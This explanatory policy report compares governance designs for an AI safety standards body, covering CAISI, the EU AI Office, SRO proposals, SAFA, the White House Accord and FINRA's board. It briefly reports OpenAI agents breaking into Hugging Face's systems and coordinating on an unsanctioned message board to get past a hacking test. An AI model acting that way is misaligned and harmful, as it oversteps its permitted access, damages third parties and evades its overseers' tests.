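# Who should govern an AI safety standards body

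## What an AI safety standards body does, and who could be in charge of it

An AI safety standards body writes safety requirements for AI systems and checks or enforces compliance with them. It is mainly concerned with frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time, and with the few companies that build them, called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other hazardous or technical industries, such as nuclear power and stockbroking, have had similar bodies for decades. AI has parts of such a body and several competing proposals for one, but there is no agreement on who should be in charge.

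Three government organisations hold the main pieces. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards unit. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department that tests leading models before their release. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding assistants. Of the three, only the AI Office has the power to punish a company. (In autumn 2026 CAISI officially became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order, which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes, had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

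The question of who should run such a body became urgent in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production infrastructure. Within a week OpenAI said that the intruder was its own and called the incident "unprecedented" (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). For weeks the public knew only what the two companies chose to publish, which was a detailed report from Hugging Face and seven bullet points from OpenAI (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The scale emerged only in late August, when METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without constant human direction) had attacked Hugging Face over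 six days. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to work out how to get past a hacking test (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI itself had asked METR and a second group, Redwood Research, to investigate, and had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

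### Five jobs

People who call for an "AI regulator" may have any of five jobs in mind. One is writing standards, which set out what developers must or should do. For example, CAISI's "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response", published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is voluntary guidance on models still being trained or tested. The mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers only voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers.

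Testing a model means finding out what it can do, especially whether it can do anything dangerous. CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because testers cannot find out whether a model is able to do something dangerous if it refuses to try.

Licensing a release means deciding whether a model may go on the market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face made its disclosure. Under the plan, developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that companies would take part voluntarily at first, but that the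 review would later become a condition of deployment in the United States and so work as a licence.

Punishing a breach takes legal power. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

A standards body hears appeals from developers that think it has made a wrong decision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out an appeals process for a proposed American body, in which a developer would appeal first to the body's own board, then to the government agency that supervises it, and then to a federal court. The body would be a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's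 supervision. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the SRO for American brokers.

One organisation could do all five jobs, or several could share them. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to Congress that would divide them widely, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, independent evaluators would run the tests, the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge could order one. Thomas would put rule-writing, examination and the lighter penalties under a single board. Nguyen and colleagues want the people who define "safe" to be structurally and financially separate from the people who run the tests. Each arrangement has a drawback. An organisation that both writes rules and tests against them soon learns where the rules fail, but it has a motive to overlook those failures.

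### Five decisions behind "who governs"

Someone has to create the body, appoint and dismiss its heads, pay for it, write its rules, and have the power to overrule it. Different people can fill these roles, and CAISI and the SRO that Thomas proposes differ on who fills each one.

| Decision | CAISI | The proposed SRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The executive branch | Congress, by statute |
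| Who appoints and dismisses its heads | The Commerce Department | The board fills its own seats, subject to the supervising agency's veto; only the board can remove a member |
| Who pays | The federal budget | Companies that sell computing power, through a levy |
| Who writes the rules | CAISI and NIST staff, with industry; compliance is voluntary | Technical staff draft, the board approves |
| Who can overrule it | The Commerce Secretary and the White House | The supervising agency, then the federal courts |

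A weak answer in one row can make a strong answer in another much less effective. In Thomas's plan, for example, the supervising agency would approve the SRO's budget, so the board would have some reason to listen to the president even if no president could dismiss it.

### Why AI is hard to oversee

Few companies build the largest AI models. Thomas proposes membership for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. Each member would therefore hold a large share of the body's votes and employ a large share of its possible recruits. Each would also control access to its own model, which the body needs to do its work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently decide whether to give outsiders access, and that they grant it under a non-disclosure agreement,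 one release at a time.

Most of the people who understand AI systems work for the companies that build them. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can hire experts if it is willing to set up something unlike an ordinary department. Several of the institute's leaders, though, came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

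A certificate for one version of a model is of little use once the developer has altered the model, which may happen within weeks. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model at a single point in time. They also say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the top, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. The agents in the July attack were trying to get past an evaluation, so a body that relies on tests also has to plan for models that attack them.

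Some results may also be state secrets. If a tester learns that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, that finding is useful to attackers. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would produce them routinely and become a prime target for spies. Secrecy limits who can govern the body, because people without security clearance cannot see the evidence. It also makes mistakes harder to catch, since the public would have to take some decisions on trust.

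### The candidates

AI companies have the expertise, money and models to run a standards body, and Thomas argues that industry can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency can. Companies have already begun to regulate themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and AI companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord, in September. The objection to industry control is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public, and which can happen without bribery. Thomas expects that an industry body under no outside pressure would write one set of rules that met its legal duties and then stop. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluation to the credit-rating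 agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

A government can compel unwilling companies to comply, and in a democracy it answers to voters. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom followed this reasoning in recommendations published in November 2026. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The drawbacks of government control are limited expertise and politics. CNA reports that in June Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until informal negotiation ended the restrictions. Thomas takes the episode as proof that improvised control satisfies neither side. It also shows that a government can stop a model quickly,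 but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the government had good reasons, which is a large part of the case for fixed procedures.

Independent experts from universities, nonprofits or auditing firms don't sell models or run for office. A new California law sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and Nguyen and colleagues propose that institutions such as the research organisation RAND evaluate frontier models, working with civil-rights nonprofits. But experts depend on others for access and enforcement. METR and Redwood were able to publish a long analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but they had a seven-day brief and no power to order anything. Someone also has to choose the experts, and whoever does so governs indirectly.

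A group of states could be in charge, which would match the technology's international reach. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international, according to Uuk's summary of her remarks. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises LaForge and Orr's argument, reports that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. One of the precedents LaForge and Orr cite is nuclear safety, where the international body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization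 in July 2026. The main obstacle is distrust between the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs essay in Greek translation, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI, and proposes a dedicated international standards organisation as the realistic step.

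Few of the detailed plans put a single group in charge. Thomas's proposed self-regulatory organization (SRO) would have company representatives, a board with an independent majority, and a government supervisor, in the hope that each would check the others.

### Independence and accountability

A standards body is independent if it can decide on the merits without fear that an interested party will dismiss its leaders, cut its funding or reverse its decisions. It can be largely independent of companies but hardly independent of politicians, or the reverse. It is accountable if it must answer for its decisions to someone who can correct them or replace the people responsible. Most people want both independence and accountability, but past a certain point, increasing one reduces the other.

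Thomas's plan would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board itself remove them, because he writes that since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Suppose that such a board ignores a warning from its own staff and clears a model that then helps someone carry out a serious attack. If the people responsible worked in a government department, the president could replace them the next day, and voters could hold the president to account for the choice. Under Thomas's plan, neither the president nor voters could remove them. The rule would prevent a president from punishing the board for an honest finding, but it would also protect the board when it was negligent. Thomas's remedy is the supervising agency, which would approve the SRO's rules, hear appeals and have the power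 to sanction the SRO. That restores much of the accountability, but it also gives politicians back some of the influence that the removal rule took away.

CAISI is near the opposite end. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking the post in April 2026, and the Commerce Department gave no reason and named an acting head, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's officials, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems, and neither account describes interference with a test. But very few layers of management now separate the testers from an elected president, and little would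 protect a tester whose results the president disliked. The EU AI Office has no separate legal standing either. The definition that accompanies EU AI Act's *Recital 162* makes it a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission.

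## Whether authority comes from companies, national law or a treaty

An AI safety standards body needs authority, or developers can ignore it. That authority can come from an agreement among companies, a national statute or a treaty between states. Whoever founds the body can usually also change or close it.

| | Company agreement | National statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the body | The founding companies | The legislature | The governments that sign and ratify |
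| Who can change it | The members, under a charter they wrote | The legislature | The member states, usually by a large majority |
| Who can abolish it | The members, by leaving or by refusing to pay | The legislature | The member states together; one state can usually withdraw alone |
| Whom it binds | Companies that join, for as long as they stay | Every company that operates in the country | States, which must then bind companies through their own laws |

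A company agreement is the quickest to make because no parliament has to vote on it. A few chief executives can found a body within months. But if the body tells a member to hold back a model for three months while a rival outside the agreement is about to launch, the member can either comply and lose customers or resign. A contract can discourage resignation with a notice period or a forfeited deposit, but the members write the contract and can leave those terms out.

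A company can escape a statute only by leaving the market. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there and propose a new regulator to enforce them. On the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Even with that commitment, a regulator is some way off. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came with no draft bill, no starting date and no threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover.

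American statutes are hard to pass because both houses of Congress have to agree and the president can veto the bill. This also makes a body created by statute hard to abolish, although Congress can still deny it funding. Presidents often use executive orders instead, which take effect at once. An order can create an office or direct an agency, but it cannot impose duties on private companies unless a statute authorizes it, and the next president can revoke it.

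A treaty is the only one of these instruments that could hold the United States and China to the same rules, but it is also the least direct. If a treaty required models to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, each member state would still need its own law to make developers comply. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detailed ones to later agreements. That same month, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation. The United States is unenthusiastic about the idea. Its national cyber director, Sean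 Cairncross, told a conference in Singapore in October that the new cybersecurity problems could not be handed over to international institutions.

Governments sometimes sign a declaration when they cannot get a treaty. In November six countries, among them Canada and France, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were among those that had not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

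### The proposals of June and July

The United States tried or considered nearly all of these routes during 2026, starting with an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump signed in early June. The National Law Review's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

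OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. It wanted a civilian agency to take the lead. The company preferred CAISI's scientists to the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's summary of the plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), calls for a national framework built on what state safety laws already have in common, a stronger CAISI, and a government-wide plan for coping with attacks and accidents. The evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out. The commentary adds that most of what the scheme needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers rather than OpenAI would have to build much of it.

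Eight days later Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules. Amodei had earlier supported a federal transparency standard. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the risks have now arrived and that the law should treat frontier models like cars, aircraft or drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if made carelessly. He wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft. A frontier model would have to go through technical testing and auditing, and if it fell short of high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

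Under Anthropic's accompanying Advanced AI Framework, qualified third parties would run compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could then block a model or pull it from the market if it posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Much of the testing would therefore be in private hands, while the state would require it and act on the results. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) called the plan far more aggressive than most people had suggested.

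The comparison with aviation is weakest on measurement. Engineers broadly agree on how to show that an aircraft is airworthy, but experts still dispute the tests for frontier models. An agency with a veto from its first day would have to rely on those tests, and could easily block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

The plan from Google's side came in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published on 14 July. (He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair.) The essay proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The government would oversee the body, industry would probably provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

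The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide whom it covers. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. Models below the thresholds, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt. Developers of Frontier-class models would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff, secure their systems and spend enough on safety research.

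For tests that touch national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. At first it would consult developers when writing the tests. Later it would build "held-out" tests that developers never see, so they could not train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among all frontier developers.

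The review, in the 30 days before a release, would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory once the testing protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the protocol was good enough, or under which law the government would act. The tests would stay voluntary until someone made that judgement and had the power to act on it. Brokers cannot opt out of FINRA because federal law backs its authority. An AI body would almost certainly need Congress to give it similar backing.

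Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the heads of the three companies broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before public release and that the United States should set the terms. They differed on whether the government alone should have the final say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already proposed in the Financial Times an American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Even before any treaty existed, that threat could give the forum some power over countries that wanted American models, though it would have less over China, which has its own.

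Hassabis's plan was the best received. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella praised it in public, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". One reason may be that it postponed the hardest question, which was whether anyone should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. A company could support the body in July without accepting that anyone would ever have that power.

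### The Treasury's plan and the order that stalled

Within three days of Hassabis's essay, a similar plan had reached the White House. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises American stock markets and FINRA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

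The plan was aimed at both Wall Street, which wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the AI companies. The companies wanted predictable rules after the government had forced Anthropic to disable its best models in June and had pressed OpenAI to change its own before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* described those interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. On that view, the companies were comparing a formal regulator with an improvised one, which helps explain why they so readily supported regulation.

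Much of the plan was still undecided, and Eastland and Cook could not establish which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC was a slightly odd choice, given that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held. Nguyen and colleagues thought that a body under the SEC could be a reasonable answer, but they expected governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body paid for by American companies decide what counts as safe.

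Meanwhile, the government went ahead with the voluntary reviews that Trump had ordered in June. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework under which the government could review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that had not attended the meeting therefore could not read the rules that might apply to its next model.

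Officials also drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for companies that make state-of-the-art models. The draft circulated inside the administration for several weeks, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, but went no further. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's later reporting. Both men had commercial reasons to object, since Meta would have had to submit to a scheme designed by a competitor and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains large models.

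David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises Trump, made the most general case against any such agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. The fear of queues is reasonable, given how few people can test frontier models. Hassabis's 30-day limit would partly address it, but only if the body had enough staff to finish in time. The point about China also had some force that summer, because the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a cheaper model that rivalled American ones. Sacks blamed its success on America "tying itself in knots".

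By September Bessent was also warning Congress about regulatory capture. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," he told the House Financial Services Committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, and he called for more open models instead. After that testimony, the three companies could hardly count on the Treasury to champion a body they had designed, although someone can want an industry-funded regulator and still fear that the largest companies will run it.

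If Trump had signed the order, it would have given the SRO a government supervisor and some prestige, but Congress would have had to pass a law to force Meta to join. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management and independent evaluation, but Congress was moving slowly before the November elections. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

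### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information reported that the three hoped to open the body, SAFA, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

SAFA would take on several jobs that the stalled order might have given to a supervised regulator. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, which is hard because many of those promises are too vague to check.

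The planners had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted evaluations in addition to CAISI's. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's powers to enforce its rules on members were still undefined.

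Membership is the most disputed part of SAFA. It would write the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation, so its founders would have a large say in who else counts as a frontier developer. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would hinder competitors who had no part in writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI does need guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which fits that position.

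American competition law raises a related problem, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, whatever their reasons. Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, and suggested that it could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Without a waiver, SAFA could probably publish a testing standard with little legal risk. Asking its members to delay their models together, the power Hassabis had in mind for an emergency, would be much riskier.

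SAFA's founders seem to want leaders who would reassure both parties in Washington. For chief executive or chair, the working group reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It also considered Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had reportedly not formally approached some of these people, and others might no longer be in the running, so the list is better evidence of the founders' intentions than of who will lead SAFA.

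Christiano's case also shows how hard it is to find someone with the expertise but no ties. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, so as SAFA's scientist he would have links to a company subject to SAFA's standards and to the government unit whose work SAFA might duplicate.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already founded one joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which also deals with frontier safety and industry standards. SAFA's founders want it to have more power to enforce its standards and a direct role in testing and evaluation. That would make SAFA a kind of regulator, but if its members never agree on penalties, it will differ from the Forum mainly in having auditors who issue certificates. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries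 about risk by setting up a new organisation.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the report on SAFA, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. They include the two firms whose chief executives had opposed the draft order. The accord is one page long and voluntary.

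Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promises. Internal controls should monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise accessing systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes them when they don't. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees all of this.

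The Accord differs from every proposal from June and July in that last layer, because it creates no common body. Suppose an auditor finds that OpenAI's monitoring missed an agent that was breaking into another company's servers. The auditor reports to a committee of OpenAI's directors, who decide what to do. They may be independent of the managers, but they still owe their duties to OpenAI. An auditor who found the same fault at Google would report to different directors, who could reach the opposite conclusion, and no one above the two committees could settle which was right.

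Directors on a company's board can see confidential information that no outside regulator gets, and they can dismiss the chief executive, a power no AI standards body is likely to have. A board committee can also start work at once. But a committee that wants to delay a profitable release has to overcome the company's commercial interest without any outside rule to cite.

The signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which is the closest the Accord comes to a shared institution. Crowell & Moring warn that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. On legislation, the Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

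Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's side. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, who is the defence department's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

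The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton will help run a working group on the Accord, and Michael will build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late. Ferguson's FTC can punish deceptive practices and antitrust violations under existing law, but neither power amounts to a safety standard.

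On 3 December the Force's officials and the six companies set dates, which CNA published from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announced a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether they are complying. These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask in January whether a company has an auditor. Each company still sets its own standards, so the six may differ.

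### Starting voluntarily, and the companies that stay out

Speed is the most obvious argument for starting with a voluntary body. Hassabis told Axios in July (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that he wanted his proposed organisation running before the end of the year, and that he expected far graver biological and nuclear threats within 18 months. Congress rarely moves that fast, so if he is even roughly right about the timing, a mediocre body now would be more useful than a perfect statute in 2029.

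The state of the science also favors starting with a voluntary body. A legislature that wrote today's tests into law would probably have to amend the law within a year, as models learned to pass the tests or developers found that the tests measured the wrong thing. A voluntary body can discard a bad test and try another. Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot yet punish them. After a year or two, Congress would have a working procedure to copy and some evidence about what it costs.

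The objection to a voluntary body is that it cannot bind companies that refuse to join, and those may be the ones that most need watching. Three careful developers could each hold a model back for 30 days while a fourth released a similar one untested. The public would be hardly any safer, and the careful companies would have lost a month of sales. They might accept that once or twice, but a company under pressure from investors would eventually question whether to remain a member. This is a practical worry because Meta is expected to be absent from SAFA's first round, and Moonshot has no reason to submit Kimi K3 to a group of its American rivals.

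Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without any coordination. Some of these incentives are real, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems will lose customers and face lawsuits. But most of the damage from a serious accident would fall on people who never bought the product, and OpenAI's incentives did not prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face in July.

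Voluntary commitments have a mixed record of becoming law. President Biden obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023. Three years later Trump was collecting voluntary commitments again, with no federal statute in between, although several states had passed safety laws. Voluntary schemes also keep multiplying. On 4 December, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace before executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), these principles are not designed to shape a future regulatory system. The British government separately plans to use its G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory coalition of willing countries.

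Promises like these can delay a law if politicians take them as proof that the problem is being handled. A voluntary start is still defensible, given how poor the tests are and how little Congress has passed, but the risk of delay makes the move to compulsory rules the weak point of Hassabis's plan. Congress could address this in advance with a short statute that made the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless it voted to postpone them. Companies would then have a reason to help improve the tests before that date, and those that had stayed out would know when they had to join.

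## Who sits on the board of an industry-funded body

If Congress gave an AI standards body legal force, developers could no longer withdraw from it, and its board would have real power over them. FINRA is the model for Hassabis's and Thomas's plans and for a policy paper that Google published in June. It was formed in 2007, when the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged with the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), so there is a long record of how its board works.

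### How FINRA chooses its board

Brokers must join FINRA. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* require a firm applying for membership to agree to obey the securities laws and FINRA's rules, accept its penalties and pay its fees. A member firm that refuses to hand over information can lose its membership, and with it the right to do business. SAFA would not have this power over its members.

FINRA reports that its board has 22 seats. Ten belong to the industry, eleven to independent members, whom FINRA calls public governors, and one to the chief executive. Thomas's July 2026 article counts 12 independent members and 10 from the industry. That was correct in September 2024, when FINRA reported 23 seats, but the board has since lost an independent member.

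Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and each firm votes only within its own size group. Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) elect three governors, mid-size firms elect one, and large firms (500 or more) elect three. In April 2026 there were 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, according to FINRA (2026), so a large firm's vote counted for about 18 times as much as a small firm's. The board appoints the other three industry governors, who represent particular types of business, such as investment companies.

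A nominating committee drawn from the board can nominate candidates for the elected seats. Anyone else needs signatures from 3% of the firms in that seat's size group, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones. That year the committee nominated Scott Curtis, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James, for a large-firm seat, and left the small-firm seat to candidates who had collected signatures. Curtis won. FINRA reports that his fellow governors had re-elected him as board chair a month earlier. An executive of a regulated company therefore chairs the regulator, although the by-laws give the chair little power beyond running meetings and adding items to the agenda.

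The whole board appoints the independent members from the nominating committee's list. Independent members must make up at least half of the governors on that committee, and the chief executive cannot sit on it. Industry governors can therefore hold up to half the committee's seats, and they cast ten of the board's 22 votes on whom to appoint.

Governors serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row. The terms end in different years, so no single election can replace the whole board. Two-thirds of the governors in office can remove a colleague for neglecting their duties, or for any other cause that the board thinks affects FINRA's interests. On a full board that takes 15 votes, so any eight governors can block a removal. The industry governors and the independents each have enough votes to do this for one of their own.

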